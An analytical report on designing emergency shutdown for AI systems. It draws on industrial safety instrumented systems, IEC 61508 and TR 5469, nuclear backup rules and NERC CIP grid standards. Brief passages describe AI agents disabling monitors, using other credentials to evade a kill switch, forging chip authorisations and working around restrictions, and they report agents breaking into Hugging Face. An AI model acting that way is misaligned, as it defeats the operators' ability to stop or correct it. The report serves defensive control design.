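AI developers can stop their own models much faster than a government could. At OpenAI, staff have half an hour to rule out a false alarm, and the halt that follows takes 35 seconds. According to Axios, OpenAI wants to remove this human check in the worst cases, with the stated goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

Half an hour is sometimes fast enough. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If that is right, the staff would have had plenty of time. Half an hour would be too long for an attack that took only a few minutes, such as a fast attack on a power company.

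A faster shutdown doesn't help if the AI monitor misses the attack or an agent disables the monitor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. These findings are a good reason to have outsiders attack such systems regularly and to avoid relying on AI monitors alone.

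Other designs cut off what an AI needs to work. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that the agent needs for its task. The company says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. The switch doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but an agent that has obtained other credentials might carry on.

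In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building the switch into AI chips. Each chip would run only with a valid authorisation, so the authorities could stop it by not renewing the authorisation. They wouldn't need to send a shutdown message, which an AI could block. To keep the chip running, the AI would have to forge an authorisation or break the chip's protection.

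Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says engineers would need to harden them against sophisticated tampering. Countries with advanced chips would also have to agree to use the technology. The office that issues authorisations would need to be independent of AI, or the AI might approve its own chips.

### Can a switch be both fast and independent?

A data centre could have both an automatic halt that acts in seconds and a separate physical disconnect that staff operate by hand, as long as either can stop the AI and neither can block the other. Many server rooms already have an emergency power-off button, usually for fires. To stop an AI reliably, the button would also have to cut power from the batteries and generators, and someone on site would need the authority to press it.

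Suppose the automatic halt fails in one dangerous case out of ten and the manual path in one out of five. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together in only one case out of fifty. If the two paths share a network, or the person at the button waits for the AI monitor to raise the alarm, the failures are related and much of the benefit of having two paths disappears. The manual path therefore needs its own wiring and its own way of detecting trouble, such as reports from outside victims or unexplained power use.

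Having two ways to stop also means more false alarms, so the automatic halt should act alone only where stopping does little harm, such as pausing a research agent for an hour. If a hospital or a grid operator depends on the model, a person should confirm the halt first, or the halt should switch users to a fallback at the same time. Restarting should need both the automatic checks and a person's approval, because delaying a restart is usually much safer than delaying a halt.

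### Could the switch itself cause the disaster?

Critics worry that a mandatory switch would do more harm than a rogue AI. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* opens with an imagined AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The piece calls such scenarios good science fiction but bad policy.

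It is reasonable to worry about a central switch, because anyone who stole its credentials or forged an order could shut down AI for every business that used it. A hostile state might try to do this. A genuine order might also be a mistake. Chips that need regular authorisation have a similar weakness, because a fault at the issuing office could stop them everywhere.

Much depends on the design. If each disconnect works only by hand at its own site, an attacker can't trigger it over the internet and would need people at many sites to cause a national outage. Operators can call back to confirm a shutdown order, and the order can require two people's approval. Lieu and Moran's bill would also have CISA consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability, so that a full shutdown isn't the only choice.

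The locked-out controllers are a good argument for a physical switch, because operators don't need a password to use a breaker. Attackers would still have a target without the mandate, since OpenAI has already built a central halt for its own reasons. A law could require better protection for such systems and a manual alternative to them. It couldn't prevent every mistaken shutdown, so services that depend on AI would still need a tested way to run without it.

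## How do plant safety systems keep emergency shutdown separate from machine learning?

The safety instrumented system (SIS) that shuts down a chemical plant or refinery in an emergency is separate from the equipment that runs the plant from day to day. It is probably the closest existing model for the independent disconnect that a data centre would need. Machine learning now runs some of the day-to-day controls, and standards bodies are working out whether to allow it in the SIS itself.

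### From the pressure sensor to the valve

Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, use a pressure vessel to explain how a safety instrumented system (SIS) works. Two sensors measure the pressure and send their readings to a safety controller, or "logic solver", which compares them with a limit that engineers have set. If the pressure is too high, the controller closes a shutdown valve. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip. It requires no human decision in the moment and works even if the ordinary controls have failed.

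In many plants, electric power holds a shutoff valve open and a spring closes it if the power fails, so a cut wire or a dead controller shuts the plant down instead of leaving it unprotected. The ISO 13577 standards for industrial furnaces, excerpted on nlfnorm.cz, require this arrangement for protective systems.

Plant safety systems use deliberately simple logic. The textbook chapter *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that the standards restrict safety software much more than control software so that engineers can verify all of it. For example, ABB forbids loops in safety programs written in one of the languages its controllers accept.

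Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) after analyzing the risk. For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means it fails less than once in every 10 times it is needed. The limit is one in 100 for SIL 2, one in 1,000 for SIL 3 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

Much of this reliability comes from testing. A shutdown valve that hasn't moved for years may have stuck without anyone knowing. If a trip develops a hidden fault about once in 100 years and technicians test it every year, faults stay hidden for about six months on average. The trip is then out of action 0.5% of the time, which is within SIL 2. Testing twice a year would halve that figure, but Lundteigen points out that it wouldn't make the equipment itself more reliable.

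### What one shared fault does to the odds

Suppose the ordinary controls let the pressure reach a dangerous level once every ten years, and the trip fails 0.5% of the time. An accident requires both, so the plant can expect one every 10 ÷ 0.005 = 2,000 years.

This assumes that the cause of the high pressure has nothing to do with whether the trip works. Now suppose that 5% of these dangerous demands come from a fault that also disables the trip, such as a bad sensor that both systems use. The trip always fails in those cases, and it still fails 0.5% of the time in the other 95%. Its overall chance of failing when needed is

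0.05 + (0.95 × 0.005) = 0.05475

and the expected interval between accidents falls to 10 ÷ 0.05475, or about 183 years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The owner has paid for a SIL 2 trip and is getting SIL 1 protection.

A more reliable trip would barely help. One ten times as reliable would raise the interval to only 198 years, and a perfect one would raise it to 200. Reducing shared faults from 5% of demands to 0.5% would raise it to about 1,000 years.

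An AI controller might well reduce dangerous demands by keeping the process steadier. But if it also introduced the 5% shared fault, it would have to cut demands from one every 10 years to one every 110 years to get the plant back to 2,000 years. It could introduce such a fault if it cleaned up sensor readings that the trip also used, or if it could change the trip's settings.

### How IEC 61511 separates safety from control

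IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS). Owners who don't want to hold their ordinary control system to safety standards must keep it separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the SIS. The standard also bars the two systems from sharing a device whose failure could both create a danger and stop the SIS from responding to it, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

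This rule deals with the 5% case and applies whether or not the ordinary controls use AI. It requires independence, so a model may run the plant as long as it can't interfere with the trip. The furnace standards are stricter about sensors. They require the protective system to have its own, but allow the two systems to exchange information if this can't compromise safety. An AI tool could therefore read the safety sensors without being able to alter what the trip receives.

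The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide from an industry group, lists the standard's reasons for separating the SIS from the ordinary controls. Separation reduces shared failures, makes the SIS easier to check and to protect from hackers, and lets engineers change the ordinary controls freely, which they do far more often than they change the SIS. The last reason matters more with machine learning, because every retraining is a change. If the model shares a controller with the trip, someone should check after each retraining that the trip still works.

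The guide describes four designs, from the most separate to the least.

| Design | What control and safety share | What this means for AI on the control side |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, and the suppliers are often different | It has no connection through which to affect the trip |
| Interfaced | A simple data link | It can affect the trip only if the link carries commands or settings |
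| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the workstation that engineers use to program both | It might reach the trip's program through the workstation |
| Common | The controller itself | It may send commands to the same device that runs the trip |

By 2017, the 61508 Association was already calling the air gap a "legacy concept". Integrated systems were becoming more common, though few plants had put both functions in one controller. All four designs can carry a safety certificate, so a regulator can't tell from a certificate alone how separate the two systems are. Suppliers of the more integrated designs use separate processors, diverse software and access controls to keep the functions apart. These measures may work well, but an inspector has to understand the software to check them, whereas an inspector can check an air gap mostly by following the cables.

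### When attackers reached the safety controllers

In 2017, attackers broke into the networks of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. They tried to install their own code on the controllers, but a mistake made the controllers shut down the plant, which led investigators to the intrusion. The controllers had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

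The safety controllers were separate machines from those that ran the process, and they would probably have survived an ordinary failure of the control system. But someone who could use the workstation could still affect them. An AI agent with permission to do engineering work could have the same access without breaking in, and so could a vendor with a remote connection. The physical key is a cheap defence. Software can't turn it, so it is effective as long as someone turns it back after maintenance.

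### Bypasses and paperwork

Technicians often have to bypass a trip, for example to replace a sensor without stopping the plant. If they bypass the 0.5% trip for 1% of the year, which is less than four days, its average chance of failure rises to about 1.5%. The interval between accidents then drops from 2,000 years to about 670, unless something else protects the vessel during the bypass. Lundteigen lists such compensating measures, and monitoring them, among the basic requirements. An AI assistant that planned maintenance could reduce the time spent on bypass, but it could also recommend a bypass while the process is unstable. A plant should at least require a person to approve each bypass, with a time limit that the AI can't extend.

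AI could also weaken a trip without being connected to it. Myklebust and colleagues suggest using AI assistants to check hazard analyses for consistency, convert safety specifications into machine-readable form and classify equipment failures. Engineers use the failure classifications to decide how often to test, and they may test less often if the calculated failure rate is low enough.

Suppose the trip develops a hidden fault once in 100 years, and an assistant wrongly labels half of these faults as safe. Engineers will calculate a rate of one in 200 years and may test the trip every two years instead of every year. If they do, the calculated failure rate will still be 0.5%, but the trip will actually fail 1% of the time, halving the interval between accidents to 1,000 years. A ban on AI in the safety controller wouldn't prevent this, but having an engineer recheck a sample of the classifications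 probably would.

### Does IEC 61508 ban AI?

IEC 61508 is the general standard behind IEC 61511, and suppliers use it to certify safety controllers. In the current edition, from 2010, tables in Part 3, which covers software, mark AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). The standard takes no position at SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021). Lundteigen writes that this edition "does not permit" AI, which is somewhat stronger than the standard's wording. Suppliers who use a technique that the standard doesn't recommend are supposed to justify it and get the assessor's agreement, so AI isn't absolutely banned, though the assessor would need a lot of persuading.

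The entry is also narrower than it looks. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that it concerns AI that corrects faults, for example by rearranging a control system after part of it breaks. That would make the system unpredictable just when people need to rely on it. The paper doesn't apply the entry to every use of machine learning, and a neural network that decides when to trip a reactor is a different case.

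This loophole would be of little use to a supplier, because the trip would still need a clear specification and predictable behaviour. Lundteigen explains that both are difficult with a trained model, because its specification is implicit in its training data and it may behave unexpectedly if that data was incomplete. Engineers therefore have nothing precise to check the model against, and they can't review it line by line as they would an ordinary program.

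Engineers once raised similar objections to ordinary software. Until the 1980s, safety systems used relays, and many engineers doubted that programmable controllers could replace them. They worried that software faults could stay hidden for years and that programs were too easy to change. The industry then developed ways to use software safely, and the IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. Machine learning may follow the same course, but the industry solved the software problem largely by restricting programs until people could verify them, and the same restrictions would remove much of what makes a neural network useful.

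### The new edition

The 2025 draft of the next edition would replace the blanket advice against AI with a classification. *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft scope of Part 1 published by the British standards body BSI, covers "class I" software, which engineers can develop and check with existing safety standards. It also covers "class II" software, which needs extra methods, if suppliers meet the additional requirements of a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes "class III" software, for which no adequate methods exist. Confusingly, *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, BSI's draft scope of the software part, includes all three classes.

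The final version may be more cautious than the draft. In its summary of changes to Part 1, IEC (2026) mentions a clarification about AI but limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers to outside guidance for the rest. If the final text keeps the draft's approach, a supplier could use a trained model in a certified trip after showing that the model belonged in class I or II. The dispute would then be over who decides the model's class, rather than whether AI is allowed.

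The committee circulated the draft of Part 3 for a vote in February 2025, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC 61511 has not changed yet. The set that IEC (2026) sells under this year's date still contains the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment.

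TS 22440 will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together. According to BSI, it deals with AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The vote on the examples closed on 10 April 2026, according to IEC. The requirements matter most, because the draft of IEC 61508 relies on them for class II. A supplier can't properly claim to meet them until they are final.

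Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk. Kindermann adds that people might one day have to explain why they didn't use AI, if it would have prevented an accident.

### How close may AI come to the trip?

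The three classes come from an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report also sorts AI by how close it is to the safety function.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| A | Inside the safety system, either deciding (A1) or not (A2) | A model that decides when to trip, or one that only diagnoses faults |
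| B | In the development of the safety system | A tool that helps write the trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside, and unable to affect it because of segregation | A maintenance model that only receives data |

At level D, existing safety methods are enough for any class of AI, even a model that keeps learning while in use. At the other levels, the model must stop learning before it is installed, and the report offers no accepted method for class III. The report places most deep learning models in class II or III.

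A plant might easily claim level D when it should claim level C. An AI that runs the process can make dangerous pressures more frequent even if it has no connection to the SIS. If demands come every two years instead of every ten, the 2,000-year interval falls to 400, even though the trip works as before. Engineers chose the trip's SIL assuming one demand every ten years, so they need to recheck that assumption when an AI takes over the process.

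### A supervisor and a simple backup

When a safety function includes AI, TR 5469 suggests surrounding the model with simpler parts. Myklebust and colleagues show how this could work in an SIS. The trained model reads the sensors and proposes an action. A supervisor, which may be a person, a conventional program or another AI, compares the model's output with a range known to be safe. If the output falls outside this range, the supervisor can restrict it or switch to a backup. The backup is a person or a simple non-AI system that can do little more than bring the plant to a safe state.

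Flehmig, a doctoral researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), presented an extension that addresses how models deteriorate in use. This may happen because someone replaces a camera with one of a different resolution, or because the process drifts away from the conditions in the training data. In the NTNU design, a monitoring component watches the model, its inputs and its outputs, and keeps an index of how far the model has degraded. It reports to a separate supervisor, who should be a human. Another component can retrain the model offline, and engineers test the new version before it replaces the old one. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a related extension that also adds a guard on the model's inputs.

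A human supervisor works well for problems that develop over weeks, because a person can notice that the index is getting worse and take the model out of service. But a person can't react in time to save a vessel that will burst in ten seconds, so the switch to the backup would have to be automatic in that case.

Checking outputs against a safe range also works better for valve control than for trips. If a model sets a valve to any position between 0 and 100%, a supervisor can cap it at 80%. A trip has only two outputs, "shut down" and "keep running", and both are normal. To detect a wrong "keep running", the supervisor has to compare the pressure with a limit, which makes it a conventional trip itself.

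It may be simpler to keep the conventional trip and let the model also trigger a shutdown but never prevent one. Suppose the model catches 80% of the cases that the conventional trip misses, and the two fail for unrelated reasons. The interval between accidents would rise from 2,000 years to 10,000. The plant would have more false alarms, which cost money and carry some risk because restarting a plant can be dangerous. But an error in the model couldn't stop the conventional trip from working.

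Replacing the trip with the model would require much stronger evidence. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how engineers can verify machine-learning systems in safety-critical uses. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, acknowledges a gap between AI methods and conventional standards, which suppliers would have to fill with other safety arguments. One could be a long record of safe operation, but *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* puts the failure-free hours needed at 3 million for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A single machine would need about 340 years to reach the lower figure. The hours from many machines could be combined, but retraining the model would arguably restart the count.

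### Thirty-five days of AI control

AI has advanced furthest in process control, which is kept separate from emergency shutdown. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement-learning system control a distillation unit at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days. The system had first learned on a simulator, by trial and error, which actions brought the best results. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automation couldn't control this part of the process well. The AI kept the product within specification while making good use of waste heat. The plant's safety system stayed in place throughout.

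ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, adopted the system for regular use in 2023 after about a year of operation. Yokogawa reported that the system used about 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa has since installed several such AI controllers at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant.

The trial is good evidence that AI can run a difficult process with a conventional SIS as protection, but it is little evidence of how often the SIS will have to act. If dangerous demands normally come once in ten years, a plant has about a 1% chance of seeing one in 35 days. To be 95% confident that demands come no more often than that under AI control, engineers would need about 30 years of operation without one. They could learn faster by counting smaller deviations, such as how often the pressure came within 10% of the trip limit, and by combining records from many plants.

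Keeping the old safety system was the right choice because Yokogawa and JSR could rely on a trip that engineers already knew how to test, as long as the AI couldn't affect it. They didn't have to prove that the AI would never make a dangerous mistake, which would have been nearly impossible.

### Nuclear plants plan for bad safety software

Nuclear regulators also prepare for a failure of the safety system's own software. Nuclear plants usually have several copies of each safety channel, but if all of them run the same program, one hidden mistake could disable them all. In 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy for digital safety systems that requires controls in the main control room for starting critical safety functions by hand. These controls and their displays must be independent of the safety computers and different in design.

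The NRC's staff guidance has called for connecting the manual controls downstream of the digital safety system's outputs, so that the signal from the operator's switch reaches the pump or breaker without passing through any safety software. The separate displays are just as important, because an operator who sees a normal reading from a faulty computer has no reason to use the switch.

A 1984 NRC regulation requires pressurised water reactors to have an automatic backup, diverse from the main reactor trip system, that starts emergency feedwater and stops the turbine if the reactor fails to shut down when it should. The backup must be independent of the trip system at every step from the sensor's output to the final device. The regulation doesn't require separate sensors, so a faulty shared sensor could still give both systems a wrong reading.

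These rules don't mention machine learning, but they would protect against a faulty model much as they do against a faulty program. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* reports that IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear safety software, goes further and bans AI at high integrity levels.

Since 2023, the NRC has relaxed its policy somewhat by letting applicants use risk analysis to justify how they deal with shared software failures. This is sensible when the analysis is based on good failure data, as it may be for a pump or a relay. Nobody has comparable data for a neural network used to trip a reactor, so an applicant proposing one would have a weak case for giving up the manual controls.

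Chemical plants could copy the nuclear arrangement, but manual controls would help only where operators have time to use them. If a vessel could burst in seconds, the second path has to be automatic too. Many vessels already have a relief valve that serves this purpose, which the pressure pushes open without any computer.

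## Do North American grid security standards restrict AI in control rooms?

The mandatory standards for North America's high-voltage grid don't mention AI as a control-room tool or require operators to show that they can work without it. They limit how AI can connect to the grid's most important computers, but only because the same limits apply to all software there. By contrast, US nuclear rules require manual controls that bypass the safety computers.

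NERC drafts the standards and the industry votes on them. In the United States, a standard becomes binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it, and utilities that violate it can then be fined. In Canada, provincial authorities decide whether a standard becomes binding. FERC (2026) approved a new security standard for smaller sites, effective 26 May, because a coordinated attack on many of them could do much more damage than an attack on one.

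FERC can't write a standard itself, but it can order NERC to produce one. It did so in July, according to *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026), and NERC filed the resulting data centre proposal in November. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, quotes NERC's definition of the sites concerned as covering buildings used for AI training and deployment. But this treats AI as a large user of electricity and has nothing to do with AI in the control room.

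### The 15-minute test

The cybersecurity standards are called Critical Infrastructure Protection, or CIP. Under CIP-002, each utility lists the computer systems that matter to the "bulk electric system", roughly the equipment that runs at 100 kilovolts or more. Under NERC's glossary, a programmable device belongs on the list if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm important grid equipment within 15 minutes of the device failing to work or working wrongly. The utility can't use the grid's spare equipment as a reason to leave a device off the list.

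The utility then rates each system as high, medium or low impact. The largest control centres are high impact, and most of the requirements below apply only to high- and medium-impact systems.

The voltage limit matters in an emergency where an operator disconnects a data centre but keeps a hospital running. A large data centre probably connects at high voltage, while the hospital is more likely to be on the local distribution network, which CIP mostly doesn't cover. CIP may therefore protect the breaker that stops the AI but not the switches that keep the hospital supplied.

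An AI that forecasts tomorrow's demand fails the 15-minute test, so CIP doesn't cover it in its own right. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, says that machine learning makes forecasts more accurate and reliable. But if a model runs at 10 a.m. and underestimates the next day's 5 p.m. peak by 2,000 megawatts, the shortage appears 31 hours later, when it may be too late to start the slower power plants. This error could hurt more people than the failure of many systems on the list. If the utility installs the forecaster on the same protected network as the control systems, most of the same protections apply to it. A model that forecasts the next five minutes and feeds its result straight into generator controls would pass the test.

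An AI adviser in the control room is harder to classify. EPRI, the electric industry's research institute, offers an assistant that ranks alarms and answers operators' questions about them in plain English (EPRI, 2026). Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents another alarm tool, which runs on the grid operator's own premises. Suppose a line trips and overloads a neighbouring line, and the operator has ten minutes to relieve the overload. If the assistant ranks the overload fortieth, or recommends opening the wrong breaker, the damage could come well within 15 minutes.

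An assistant that operators rely on in emergencies should probably be on the list, because NERC's definition makes no exception for tools whose advice a person reviews, and it covers misuse as well as loss. A utility could object that the assistant doesn't operate anything and that the original alarms are still on another screen. The utility also makes the first decision, and it could reasonably leave off a tool that only reads a copy of the data on the business network.

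An AI that opens high-voltage breakers clearly belongs on the list of systems covered by CIP, because one wrong command takes effect in seconds. But CIP does not prohibit the systems on that list, so it allows a utility that follows the security rules to let a neural network open breakers at a major substation.

Low-impact ratings leave a larger gap. Suppose one company's AI controls thirty solar farms of 60 megawatts each. Together they come to 1,800 megawatts, which is above the 1,500 at which a control centre for generators becomes medium impact. FERC's auditors found similar arrangements in 2026, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an account of the staff report by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. Affiliates and outside companies controlled several generator operators' plants from one place, while each operator rated itself as low impact.

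### Network and purchasing rules

CIP-005 requires utilities to put their high and medium impact systems behind an electronic perimeter. Outside traffic has to pass through known access points, and the utility must block any connection it has no recorded reason to allow. It must also be able to detect remote vendor connections and cut them off.

The CIP standards keep breaker controls somewhat independent of AI, because a model in the cloud can't connect to them unless someone approves the connection. The power to cut off vendors' remote access is probably the closest thing in CIP to an off switch for AI. It wouldn't stop a model that the utility had installed inside its security perimeter, because that model needs no remote connection.

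The perimeter also depends on firewalls, which may use AI. CIP requires utilities to protect firewalls from tampering, but not to provide another route for an operator's command if a working firewall wrongly blocks it.

The command may also be weakly protected after it leaves the control centre. NERC (2026) explains in its CIP Roadmap, a review of whether the standards are keeping up with new risks, that the rule on protecting communications covers only links between control centres. Links from a control centre to a substation often run over a telephone company's lines, and many use old protocols with no built-in encryption. An attacker or AI agent that got into the telephone network might be able to alter a command on its way to the breaker.

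The supply chain standard, CIP-013, covers purchasing and requires a utility to plan how its vendors will report security incidents, disclose weaknesses and prove that software is genuine. These are sensible requirements for an AI vendor, but genuine software can still give bad advice. The standard doesn't require a vendor to disclose what data it trained a model on or how often the model is wrong.

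### Who has to be in the control room

NERC's operating standards come closer to requiring human control. Under PER-003, the people who run the high-voltage grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate, so a utility can't leave a control room to an AI. TOP-001 requires transmission operators to keep their part of the grid reliable by acting themselves or by giving instructions to others. NERC defines such an instruction as a command by operating personnel, which seems to rule out an AI giving one in its own name.

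None of this limits what AI may do under a certified operator's supervision. The operator may read out an instruction that a model drafted, or watch while software switches the utility's own equipment. The standards also don't require a button that turns the software off.

Training rules leave a similar gap. PER-005 requires utilities to train operators for their tasks and check that the operators can perform them. Some utilities must also use simulators for emergency training. The standard doesn't require an exercise without AI tools, though a utility could easily include one.

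In 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working without the operators noticing, and they missed the early stages of a blackout that affected about 50 million people. NERC's standards now require a monitor that tells operators when the alarm processor has failed. This rule is a useful precedent because it would help if an AI alarm tool crashed, but it would help much less if the tool kept producing fluent summaries that omitted a critical alarm.

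### Backup control centres

EOP-008, the standard on losing a control centre, is the best existing basis for an AI-off test. It requires grid operators to have a plan for carrying on if, for example, a fire forces them out of the building. The backup must be fully working within two hours. Every year, operators must test the plan and run the backup for at least two continuous hours.

The standard also requires that the main and backup arrangements not depend on each other. This protects against a fire, but two control centres that depend on the same AI model would still meet the requirement. If the model starts giving bad advice, moving staff to the backup centre won't help.

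EOP-008 may even make this common-cause failure more likely. It requires operators to keep the backup consistent with the main centre, which is usually wise because staff then don't have to learn a different screen during an emergency. But a utility that adds an AI adviser to its main control room will therefore tend to install the same one in the backup.

A small change would fix much of this. NERC could require grid operators to hold one of these yearly tests with every AI tool off, perhaps every second year. The staff are already travelling to the backup centre and running the grid from there, so the extra cost should be modest. Two hours wouldn't prove that they could manage for three days, but it would quickly reveal a task that nobody could do any more. (Restarting the grid after a total blackout comes under separate standards.)

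### Changes that the software record misses

CIP-010 is meant to stop anyone from changing an important system without approval. The utility keeps a baseline record of what is installed on each high or medium impact system. Someone has to authorise any change to the baseline before the utility makes it. After the change, the utility has 30 days to update the record. It also checks high impact systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

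Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that an AI tool can behave differently after a vendor updates its model, even though the CIP-010 baseline stays the same. The standard's wording supports this. The baseline consists of the operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source applications, custom software, open network ports and security patches. It doesn't mention the model's learned parameters, the instructions it receives or the data it reads.

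| What changes | Does the required baseline change? |
|---|---|
| The vendor installs a new version of the program, with a new model in it | Yes, because the version number changes |
| The vendor replaces only the model file | It depends on whether the utility counts the file as software or as data |
| The vendor updates a model on its own servers | No, because nothing on the utility's computers changes |
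| Someone rewrites the model's instructions or gives it a new source of data | Usually not |
| The model goes on learning while in use | Not unless the utility records the model file as software |
| The grid changes and no longer resembles the training data | No |

Even when the utility records a model update, CIP-010 requires little that would reveal whether the model behaves worse. The utility must identify which security controls the update might affect before making the change, and check afterwards that they still work. For high impact systems, it must normally also test the change before live use, but this test covers security controls too. A utility could confirm that the ports are closed and the passwords work without checking whether the new model recommends opening the right breaker.

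This is a bigger problem than the absence of model files from the baseline. If NERC only added them, utilities would know that a model had changed but not whether it had become worse.

Conventional automation has some of the same weakness under CIP-010, because the current at which a relay trips isn't part of the baseline either. But another NERC standard, PRC-027, requires utilities to have a process for developing and reviewing new relay settings, while no equivalent standard covers trained models.

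Utilities can record a digital fingerprint of each model file without waiting for a new rule. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. They can also keep a set of past grid emergencies, say 500, and test every new model on them before operators see it. For a model on a vendor's servers, the utility would need a contract that forbids updates without notice, or it could repeat the test weekly.

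If a vendor's update lets an advisory tool send commands, a utility that had left the tool off its CIP list may need to add it. CIP-002 requires a review of the list only once every 15 months, so a utility that overlooked the update might not notice for more than a year. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* raises the question of which updates should reopen the classification. Any update that gives a tool new access or lets it act on its own should reopen it.

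### What NERC and FERC have said about AI

In a November 2024 white paper, NERC reported that AI was already in use in real-time operations and said human operators should have the final say. The paper was guidance, and it did not cover the cloud or the supply chain. Those were large omissions, because many utilities will get their models from a vendor and run them on another company's computers.

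The CIP Roadmap of January 2026 gives AI a low priority. NERC's staff began with 34 security risks and scored 22 of them for likelihood, impact and existing protection. The targeting of AI tools came 21st, ahead only of "regulatory lag". Its score was 4.5, against 10.3 for the supply chain. Companies in the industry ranked it 18th. None of the recommendations mentions AI, though NERC does want faster work on standards for cloud services, where it sees growing use of AI. (Its draft "100-series" would create a parallel set of CIP rules for the cloud, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026).)

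The ranking is weak evidence that AI in control rooms is safe, partly because NERC assessed only the danger of attackers poisoning a model's training data. In its example, poisoned data makes an automatic voltage system move transformer settings back and forth until some customers lose power. NERC didn't assess the risk that a model makes the same mistake without an attacker, or that an agent works around its restrictions.

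The scoring method also gives familiar dangers higher scores, since past incidents count towards likelihood. That is reasonable for ransomware, which has a long history, but a new technology will score low until something goes wrong. NERC's staff finished the Roadmap before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. NERC cautions that the scores are better read as rough categories than as a precise ranking.

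A table at the end of the Roadmap matches each risk with the controls that would reduce it. It lists configuration and change management for 14 of the 22 risks, but not for AI. The only control it lists for AI is incident response playbooks, which people use after an incident starts. NERC's staff apparently didn't consider that an ordinary model update might be a risk.

By October, FERC's staff were finding AI in the systems they audited. Their report discusses AI tools with access to grid control systems or to sensitive information about them. According to Ampyx Cyber, the auditors found such tools increasingly embedded in networks that CIP covers. Utilities generally had the tools under control but handled their access in different ways. The audits covered only a small number of companies and the details are secret, so it is impossible to tell how common the tools are or whether any can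 operate equipment. But AI in these networks no longer seems limited to the few "early adopters" the Roadmap described.

The auditors placed the issue under CIP-004, which deals mainly with people's access. A utility must authorise each person according to need, check the authorisations regularly and remove a dismissed person's access within 24 hours. These rules don't fit AI agents well. An agent may work through an employee's account and have all of that employee's permissions. No resignation or dismissal prompts the utility to remove the agent's access. When a vendor replaces the model behind an account, the utility should probably treat the replacement as a new employee and authorise it again, but CIP-004 doesn't clearly require this.

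The audit report doesn't change the rules. FERC's staff reports don't bind the Commission, as the previous year's edition, *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), states at the front.

### Should the standards name AI?

The CIP standards are deliberately neutral about technology. FERC describes them as results-based, and they "do not specify a technology or method" for complying. One advantage is that an AI that opens breakers is covered as soon as someone installs it, without a new law or a dispute over whether it counts as AI. A rule about language models might be out of date by the time utilities had to follow it, and a badly written definition of AI could cover ordinary relays, as the federal definition arguably does.

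Uncertainty about new rules can also do harm. In one of the Roadmap's invented examples, a utility cancels a cloud security tool while it waits for guidance, and attackers then go undetected in its networks for more than 200 days. A vague AI rule could likewise lead utilities to cancel useful tools.

The existing CIP standards protect computers from people and software that shouldn't have access, but an AI adviser is supposed to have access. If it passes every security check and then recommends the wrong breaker, the utility may still have complied fully with CIP. Adding AI to a list of security risks wouldn't solve this, because the tool is working as installed and no one has attacked it.

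Standards can also be written quickly. NERC produced a proposal about four months after FERC's order on data centres, although utilities usually get much longer to comply. FERC could issue a similar order about control rooms.

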